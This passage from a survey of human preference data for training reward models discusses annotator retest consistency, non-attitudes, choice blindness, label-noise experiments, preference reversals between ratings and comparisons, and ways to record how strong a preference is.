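People were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value, as a noisy-comparison model predicts. Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the inconsistency came from the order of the questions, since a gamble can look better after a poor one. Repeating the questions in the same order did not change how consistent people were, which suggests that most of the noise came from the people themselves.

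People's choices became more consistent with practice, but they did not come closer to maximizing expected value. Instead, people relied more on simple rules. Annotators could do the same. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer response will have perfect retest agreement without reading either response.

People still repeat their answers more often than chance when they are close to indifferent. Two experiments, *Experience and rationality under risk* and *Ambiguity preferences for health*, adjusted the options step by step to find each person's indifference point, then repeated a question from near that point. People gave the same answer 70.8% and 76% of the time. Either they remembered some of their answers or they still had a slight preference.

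### The same responses three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest with responses from language models. In the main study, 87 people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had access to personal facts about them when it wrote one answer but not the other. Only each participant could say which answer suited them, so retesting was the natural way to check reliability.

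Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 150 repeats of each kind.

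Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as disagreement. Ties made up 18% of the usable judgments in the main study, so someone answering at random in those proportions would repeat a preference only about 41% of the time. Even the slight preferences may therefore contain some signal. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, citing the low consistency of the slight ones. This left 291 of the 673 judgments that named a winner, and 29 repeats are little evidence for excluding so many.

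Their reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But the best possible accuracy can be higher than the retest rate, just as it can be higher than the rate of agreement between annotators. If all the pairs were equally hard, it would be about 85%, so the retest rate is closer to a low estimate of the best possible accuracy than to a ceiling on it.

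Retest rates also depend on how fine the rating scale is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The average change across all 24 was a third of a point, so the other eight ratings each moved by one point. Judgments can therefore be very stable even when only 67% of ratings match exactly.

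### Noise or a change of mind

A person may answer a repeated question differently because they have reconsidered it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate such changes of mind from noise by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session with the patients' positions and features reshuffled.

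On average, participants gave something other than their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If these departures are random, two answers from the same person would match about 89% of the time at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when equal numbers of features favoured each patient, which is when conflict is most likely.

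The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. The models' predictions agreed less the further apart two sessions were. Independent noise would lower agreement by the same amount whatever the gap between sessions, so some participants had probably changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern.

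Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes due to tiredness or distraction. Developers cannot tell from choices alone which kind of change has occurred, but they can get some evidence by repeating pairs within and across sessions and recording the time of every answer. If agreement is high within sessions but low across them, people may have changed their minds between sessions, or they may have remembered their recent answers within a session.

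### Non-attitudes in PRISM and PluriHarms

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some survey questions had little connection to the answers they gave when asked again. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two alignment datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

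Researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The rate depends heavily on how researchers select the pairs. In a wider pool of almost 44,000 PRISM pairs, it was 55%.

These figures are not retest rates. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 cases had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and people can reasonably score different responses differently. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them one prompt should be rated as more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks which personal details the school holds.

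The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are closer to a retest. On these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Average ratings can fail to show this instability. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated the two requests more than 30 points apart.

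Ghafouri and colleagues studied the causes in the 44 PRISM cases where the prompt, response and model were all identical. They sorted these cases into four types and proposed a different treatment for each.

| Type | Example of one annotator's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: an answer without a preference behind it | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 (57%) | Exclude or give less weight |
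| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 (32%) | Ask the question better; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

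The 57% applies only to 44 cases, which the researchers had selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They did not classify repeated ratings that stayed the same, so the proportion of non-attitudes in the whole dataset is unknown.

The classification is also an interpretation of the texts, since nobody asked the annotators why their scores had changed. The researchers counted all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a plausible preference about them. But an annotator might find a reply to "Hello" perfectly adequate and still not know what score to give it. The difficulty would then be with the scale, and the same annotator might easily choose between this reply and a rude one.

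### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the labels a training pipeline would use. They grouped the prompts in PluriHarms into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of prompts, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

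One weakness of the measure is that it uses different prompts on the same theme instead of repeated ones. An annotator who separates dangerous requests about weapons from harmless questions about them will look less consistent than one who calls every prompt about weapons harmful, even if both would repeat every answer. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Some verdicts also change only because different people vote. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Splitting the annotators at random would show how many flips to expect by chance.

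One objection is that a richer noise model could explain the inconsistencies, for instance with separate parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise distribution would treat an answer that carries no information like one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. They argue that a pipeline should discard the first kind of answer but may keep the second. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms is associated with milder ratings, so it does not cancel out. The first reply is more persuasive, because the second relies on the variance measure and because a model could include a parameter for each annotator's strictness.

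Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies varied with the wording and type of content, and persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear items consistently. General carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but attention may also vary with content if people skim a greeting after reading a medical answer carefully.

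Repeating items need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five annotators produce 10,000 ratings for $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. Each annotator then has 100 repeats, enough to estimate a retest rate of 80% to within about 8 points. With the suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats, the margin is nearly 20 points, which is precise enough to identify only the most erratic annotators.

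### Choice blindness

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected and see whether the person notices. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps when they happened. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with 50 people who compared responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

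Each of the 50 participants judged 20 pairs of responses. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants did not detect 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of them never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", though that response called Lucifer a planet.

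A person who missed a swap may still have had a preference. They may have forgotten the wording, trusted the page or not wanted to complain. The second page showed only one response, so they could not compare the two again. Wu used AI models to trace each explanation to its source, then checked the results by hand.

| Explanation after a swap | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9%) |
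| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Matched the response shown | 42 (21%) |
| Too general to trace | 71 (35.5%) |

More explanations matched the original choice than the replacement, so many people who did not report the swap still remembered something about their original choice. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

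Participants were not asked to judge the same pair again, so the experiment gives no retest rate. To find out whether people who missed a swap had a preference, researchers could show them both responses later and ask them to choose again. They would also need a comparison group without swaps, because earlier studies found that people sometimes come to prefer the option they were told they had chosen.

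The 91% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because an ordinary pipeline stores the choice before anyone explains it and no one swaps the responses. But it suggests that developers should not treat a fluent explanation as proof of a stable preference, or rely on annotators to catch mistakes when they see only the supposedly preferred response.

### Corrupting the labels

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 training pairs from the same data. Wu trained two kinds of Bradley-Terry reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested both on unaltered labels.

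Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between winners and losers in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed at first. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. If a share $s$ of labels is reversed at random, a response that would win with probability $p$ wins in the data with probability

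$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.16$, a true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.4 and a gap of 1 to about 0.65. As long as $s$ is below one half, the better response still wins more often, so with enough data the model can rank the two correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of random label noise, and developers who care about the size of the gap should also check calibration.

Selection also got worse as the gaps shrank. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a reward model trained on corrupted labels picked the response it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded that choice. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores didn't reveal this decline, because they kept rising with the number of responses to choose from. At 50% corruption, the labels contained no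 information about quality, yet longer responses still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

These percentages refer only to errors *added* to the data. The original labels already include whatever noise the annotators produced, so developers cannot use these results to look up the effect of a given retest rate.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their gap. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps left almost no signal, and the smaller model disagreed with the uncorrupted model about the winner on 40% of test pairs. The disagreement rate was only 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs are especially dangerous, though it is not obvious why contradicting the clearest labels did less harm.

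This test distorts the labels much more than indifference would. Suppose the slightly better response wins 55% of the labels in a group of close pairs. If the annotators guessed instead, it would win 50%, and the model would learn that the responses are about equal. Reversing every label gives it 45%, which teaches the model to prefer the worse response. Replacing the labels on close pairs with coin flips would be a fairer test of indifference, because it would reverse only about half of them.

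## Preferences that reverse with the way the question is asked

Annotators who guess will often contradict themselves when asked the same question again. But an annotator can also answer each of two questions consistently and still contradict themselves between the two. For example, they might always choose the full-page chickpea recipe over the four-line version when shown both, yet always give the four-line version a higher score when rating one recipe at a time. Repeating either question would not reveal the contradiction. Psychologists call a systematic change like this a *preference reversal*, and much of what they know about it comes from experiments with gambles.

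### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired two kinds of bet with about the same expected value. A "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A "dollar bet" offered a larger but less likely win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet on its own. If they valued the bets the same way in both tasks, they would also put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

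| Experiment | Dollar bet priced higher after choosing the P bet | P bet priced higher after choosing the dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The researchers had predicted the reversals in the middle column. These were most common when students set selling prices, because they asked far too much for the dollar bets, on average $3.56 more than the expected value in the first experiment. Buying prices were lower, which made the predicted reversals less common but did not eliminate them.

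The third experiment was meant to rule out carelessness. Students saw every pair and every bet three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. They then played the bets on a roulette wheel. A random counteroffer determined whether the experimenter bought each bet, so students did best by naming its true value.

### Why random error is not enough

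Suppose each student has one true preference per pair and sometimes reports it wrongly. Let $p$ be the probability of truly preferring the P bet, $r$ the error rate in choosing and $s$ the error rate in pricing. Among all pairs, the rate of predicted reversals minus the rate of opposite reversals is then

$$(2p - 1)(s - r).$$

The difference between the shares of predicted and opposite reversals is zero if both tasks are equally noisy, however high the noise, or if true preferences are evenly split. In the first experiment, predicted reversals made up 42.5% of all pairs and opposite reversals 3.1%, a difference of 39.4 percentage points.

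Error alone could come close to producing such a difference only if nearly all students preferred the dollar bet, priced the bets fairly accurately and chose almost at random. But random choices would be unrelated to the prices, whereas students who chose the P bet priced it higher 17% of the time, compared with 6% for those who chose the dollar bet. Students also didn't describe their choices as guesses. They rated the strength of their preferences at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was just as high when their later prices contradicted their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the full set of equations and found that no possible value of $p$ fitted the data.

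Their model assumes the same three rates for everyone, so a more flexible error model would fit better. Even that model would have difficulty explaining individual cases, such as the student whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. He chose the P bet over the dollar bet all three times, but he priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the dollar bet at 500, 650 and 550.

The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when the experimenter showed how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said his view of the dollar bet had changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

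### Economists try to remove the effect

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these results as applied to economics. They listed more than a dozen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, bargaining habits that lead people to overstate selling prices, and the experimenters being psychologists. Their experiments controlled for most of these, and the reversals still occurred. Students who had chosen the P bet reversed their preference in 56% of cases when pay was fixed and in about 70% when the bets were real. Reversals in the other direction remained rare.

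Experience with gambling did not remove the effect either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas showed the same pattern, even for bets with a negative expected value.

A reversal can arise because a person's choices are intransitive, or because their choices are transitive but don't match their prices. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sum of cash as a third option. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the dollar bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the dollar bet at $6. They then choose between the P bet and $5, and between the dollar bet and $5.

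- If they take the dollar bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet, their three choices form a cycle.
- If they take $5 over both bets, they priced the dollar bet too high compared with their choices.
- If they take both bets over $5, they priced the P bet too low.
- If they take the P bet over $5, and $5 over the dollar bet, both prices were off.

Only about 10% of the reversals were cycles, while overpricing of the dollar bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds. The choices of most people who reverse could therefore fit a consistent ranking of the bets. This suggests that preference reversals are mainly a problem for alignment data that mixes methods. A scalar reward may fit either comparisons or ratings well, but no single set of scores will fit both.

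### Compatibility and contingent weighting

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the overpricing by how people arrive at a price. People start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets. A small adjustment is enough for a P bet, but a dollar bet needs a large one, and people adjust too little.

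Later researchers generalised this into the *compatibility principle*, which holds that an attribute counts for more when the answer is on the same scale as the attribute. Money therefore matters more when people set a price than when they choose. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed a broader model called *contingent weighting*, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. They also found that the attribute people consider most important counts for more in a choice than in *matching*, where people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive.

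A small change in weights can be enough. Ignore the possible losses and let a person value a bet at

$$\theta \log(\text{probability of winning}) + \log(\text{amount to win}),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight of probability relative to money. In the example pair, the P bet is three times as likely to win and the dollar bet pays four times as much, so the P bet comes out ahead when $\theta$ exceeds $\log 4 / \log 3$, or 1.26. Someone who uses a weight of 1.5 when choosing and 1 when pricing will choose the P bet and put the higher price on the dollar bet, without any noise at all.

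The second experiment supports this kind of explanation, because choices and prices depended on different attributes of the bets, which noise alone cannot produce. Across the 49 pairs, the difference between the two possible losses predicted which bet people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, but not which bet they priced higher. The ratio of the two possible wins had a correlation of 0.55 with the prices and almost none with the choices.

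### Judging one option or two

Annotators rate responses one at a time or compare them, rather than setting prices on them. Switching between rating and comparing can also reverse preferences. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes *joint evaluation*, in which a person sees the options side by side, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see one at a time. It describes an earlier study in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both offers, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated one offer at a time, 71% rated the second higher.

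That study varied both whether people compared the options and whether they used a rating scale. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the scale the same. He asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10, with an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and the rest saw only one.

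| Average salary offered | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates shown | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate shown | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The difference in the first row, taken alone, could be due to chance. The change between the two rows is far too large to be chance, and the compatibility principle cannot explain it because everyone answered in dollars.

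Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant but had little idea whether 10 programs was many or few. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 and of the programming experience at 2.1. When they saw both candidates, they could tell that 70 programs was a lot more than 10, so they gave experience more weight.

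Annotators may find it hard to judge a response's completeness without another to compare it with. An annotator who rates a chickpea recipe alone may not notice that it lacks storage advice, but will see a spelling mistake at once. Next to a fuller recipe, the omission becomes obvious. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the larger one. By analogy, when annotators rate answers separately, a long answer with one clumsy paragraph might get a lower rating than the same answer cut short before that paragraph, even if the longer version contains more useful advice.

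Hsee and colleagues point out that judging options separately and judging them side by side are ends of a continuum. Someone who rates several options in a row will remember the earlier ones, so an annotator who rates five responses to the same prompt one after another is partly comparing them.

### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, a study of early chat models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs and could answer "equal". GPT-3.5 also did both tasks. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as ties, and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons.

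| Result for a pair | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 41% | 42% |
| Tie under one method, a winner under the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

The paper's main finding is that the two methods disagree on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involve a tie under one of the methods. Coarse scores produce many ties, because two responses can both deserve a 5 without being equally good. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of pairs judged by people and 38% of those judged by GPT-3.5.

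Even these conflicts may not be preference reversals. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so differences between individuals are mixed in with differences between methods. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison task, giving half credit when only one side answered "equal". Under that rule, agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the human column of the table gives about 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Changing the method therefore appears to add little to the ordinary disagreement between people. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the table combines three people's answers on each side, which should raise agreement somewhat.

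The experiments with bets also had a prediction about which option each method would favour, which this study lacks. Without one, a conflict caused by noise looks the same as a true reversal. The paper's abstract reports that people rated dense responses higher and favoured accuracy when comparing, but in one of its worked examples, raters penalised a dense response that the comparison group preferred. Conflicting pairs also tended to have closer ratings than consistent ones, as expected if many of the conflicting pairs were near-indifferent.

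GPT-3.5 gave both sets of answers itself, so differences between people cannot explain any disagreement between them. The prompt allowed the model only to name a winner, and the researchers recorded "equal" when its choice changed after they swapped the order of the responses, which happened on 47% of pairs. These ties reflect sensitivity to order and do not show that the model found the responses equally good.

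In a smaller test, closer to Hsee's design, the researchers collected 1-to-7 ratings again but showed both responses together. They then compared the implied winners with those from the separate ratings. The results differed on 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. Working out how much of this came from showing the responses together would also require repeating the separate ratings to see how often the results changed anyway.

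The choice of method also affected the evaluation of models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they rated responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. The advantage of training on comparisons therefore disappeared when people evaluated by rating, though the rating-trained model's 0.7-point lead is well within the margin of error for 553 prompts. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may overestimate how much improvement users will notice.

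### What happened when Nvidia collected both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report, without giving figures, that early experiments with comparisons inferred from scores produced "comparatively lackluster" Bradley-Terry models. They therefore released preferences that annotators had stated directly for the HelpSteer2 pairs, and they recommend collecting data in the format developers will use.

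The direct preferences contained information that the scores had lost. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall preference for one response, and converting the scores to preferences would have recorded all of these as ties. Overall, however, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated closely with the stated preference (0.90), so frequent reversals are unlikely.

This agreement is much stronger than in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and the procedure helps explain why. Nvidia's annotators saw both responses while scoring them, so both tasks were joint evaluations. Each annotator also stated a preference right after scoring, and may have wanted the answers to match. The researchers then combined only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removes outliers. The correlation therefore does not show that ratings of isolated responses would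 agree with comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did rate responses separately, and the pairs on which they disagreed with one another were largely different under the two methods, although guessing could also produce that pattern.

Results from trained models weaken the case for a single best format. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. The best one trained on comparisons alone reached 92.7%, using a loss that accounts for the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7%. The gain is small, but it suggests that developers can benefit from both formats if each keeps its own loss.

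### Reversals in preferences generated by models

Some systems now ask a language model to judge what a user would want, based on a description of the user's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotels. One question asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Another presented two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent. If the user values item $x$ at $U(x)$ and item $y$ at $U(y)$, and the items cost $p$ and $q$, the second answer should equal

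$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

The researchers asked each question 15 times to average out random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different values in 42 to 88% of the 48 comparisons. They favoured opposite offers in one to six comparisons per model (2 to 12.5%), counting only reversals where both methods showed a statistically clear preference.

A system could therefore recommend a different hotel depending on how its developers phrased the question to the model. No people took part in the study, so it does not show which answer the user would agree with. It also concerns prices, not the quality of responses. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions, which would show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

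### Is one format more valid?

Some would object that a reversal is no reason to treat both formats as equally good, because one may be a worse measurement. The experiments with bets support this view. Most reversals came from overpricing, a mistake with a known cause, and nine of the eleven students interviewed corrected at least one answer. In the dinnerware example, people value the set with fewer usable pieces more highly when the sets are evaluated separately, which is hard to defend.

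The same reasoning favours comparisons for alignment data. Annotators need not decide what a 5 means or keep to the same standard all day, and they can see what each response leaves out. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that comparisons can be easier to obtain than absolute scores in many areas, but remain difficult for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, where an annotator who lacks the knowledge may fall back on style. In such cases, seeing a second response does not make the annotator any better at judging correctness.

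Ratings also have advantages. A user usually sees one answer, so a difference that appears only in a side-by-side view may not matter to them. For example, a slightly neater layout can determine which answer a reader prefers in a comparison, even though they would not have noticed it when reading either answer alone. Ratings can also record that both answers are unacceptable, which matters for safety.

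Whether comparisons or separate ratings are more valid depends on the purpose. Comparisons are better at revealing important omissions that are hard to notice, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction. For tone or length, where the user's own reaction is what counts, separate ratings are closer to the experience that developers want to improve. Where an answer can be checked, developers can choose between the formats by testing which more often favours the correct response.

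### Keeping the formats apart

Pooling comparisons with separate ratings can hide a preference reversal. Suppose recipe L is more thorough than recipe S but contains some typos. In a comparison, thoroughness counts for more and the reward gap between L and S is 0.6, so annotators favour L 65% of the time. In separate ratings, the typos count for more and the gap is −0.6, so the scores favour L 35% of the time. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both judgments, L wins half of them and a Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of zero. Annotators appear nearly indifferent between the recipes, although they have a preference under either method.

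A noise parameter for each format would not solve this, since changing the amount of noise can shrink or stretch a gap but cannot reverse it. The weights themselves have to differ. If $\Delta_k$ is how much better the first response is on attribute $k$, a simple model for format $m$ is

$$d_m = \sum_k w_{k,m}\,\Delta_k,$$

where $w_{k,m}$ is the weight of that attribute under that format. Developers can then choose which format's gap to use as the reward, but only if the record states how each judgment came about. It should include the wording of the question, the answer options, which responses were on screen, and whether the annotator had already scored them.

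To estimate how much the format matters, developers could have the same annotators judge a few hundred pairs by both methods and repeat each method after a delay. If judgments differed more between the methods than between repeats of the same method, the extra disagreement would reflect the format and not chance. The test would be stronger if developers included pairs in which the more thorough response has a visible flaw, and predicted in advance that comparisons would favour that response.

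## Recording how strong a preference is

Annotators can also record how strongly they preferred the winner. A reward model could then distinguish a recipe that is barely better from one that is far better, even if each pair is labeled only once. Developers first need to decide what they mean by strength.

### Three meanings of strength

*Preference strength* can mean the size of the benefit to the user, the annotator's confidence in the choice, or the consensus among annotators. A preference can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another.

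| Pair | Benefit | Confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same recipe with and without a typo | Tiny | High | High |
| Two answers on whether two medicines are safe together, judged by non-experts | Large | Low | Low |
| A four-line recipe and a full-page one | Moderate | High | Split by taste |

In the second pair, one answer may be dangerous, but annotators who can't tell which will choose hesitantly and often disagree.

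The gap between the fitted rewards of two responses reflects how consistently one person chooses between them or, with pooled labels, how much people agree. Training maximises the average reward as if the gap measured how much more one response benefits people than the other, which it does not.

*ResponseRank* argues that the size of the benefit matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0 to the user, while a bold one is worth 1 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise. The bold answer is then better, with an average value of 0.4. If the bad outcome is worth −20 instead, the bold answer's average falls to −1.1 and the plain answer is better. The outcomes rank the same way in both cases, so a ranking alone cannot show which answer is better.

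Strength ratings can also help infer preferences between items that nobody compared. If an annotator much prefers recipe A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then the annotator probably prefers B to C.

### Graded scales

The simplest method is to ask annotators how strong their preference is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, list the four grades that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) offered annotators for *Llama 2*: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade combines a tiny benefit with low confidence. An annotator with no idea which answer about the medicines is right would have to choose it, even though the difference could matter a great deal. Researchers could separate the two by asking annotators how much the difference would matter to the user and, in a second question,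 how sure they are.

Stated strength may still partly reflect confidence, since people in the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

### Response times

Interfaces can record how long each choice takes. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that collecting these times takes almost no effort and does not disturb the annotator, and that psychologists have linked response times to preference strength.

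The *drift-diffusion model* explains the link. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options and stops once the running total favours one of them by a set amount $a$. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate $v$, which grows with the difference in utility. If the noise has unit variance per unit of time, the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

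$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with reward gap $d = 2av$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$T = a^2\,\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{d/2}.$$

| Reward gap | Better response chosen | Decision time, compared with an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Fast choices therefore tend to indicate large gaps, but response times hardly distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. They are most useful for clear pairs, where nearly everyone makes the same choice and more labels add little information.

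Reading time can hide the link between decision time and preference strength. If an evenly matched pair takes 10 seconds to decide after reading, a pair with a gap of 3 takes about 4 seconds less. At 240 words a minute, reading 16 extra words is enough to cancel that difference.

Annotators also differ in caution and skill. Someone who stops at half the usual amount of evidence decides between two evenly matched answers in a quarter of the time. This speed looks like a strong preference, although stopping early halves the gap that their choices imply. A tax lawyer will quickly choose between two answers that a layperson puzzles over, because the lawyer gathers evidence faster, but the benefit to the user is the same whoever judges.

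### Asking which pair is easier to judge

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a *distinguishability query*. It shows a labeler two pairs, asks which is easier to judge, and then asks for a preference on that pair only. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the reward gaps of the two pairs, and the labeler finds the first pair easier and prefers its first option, the answers imply

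$$d_1 > |d_2|.$$

The labeler never has to choose a winner in the harder pair, but the answer still limits how large the gap between its two options can be. This avoids forcing choices between very similar options. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants could not decide on most such pairs.

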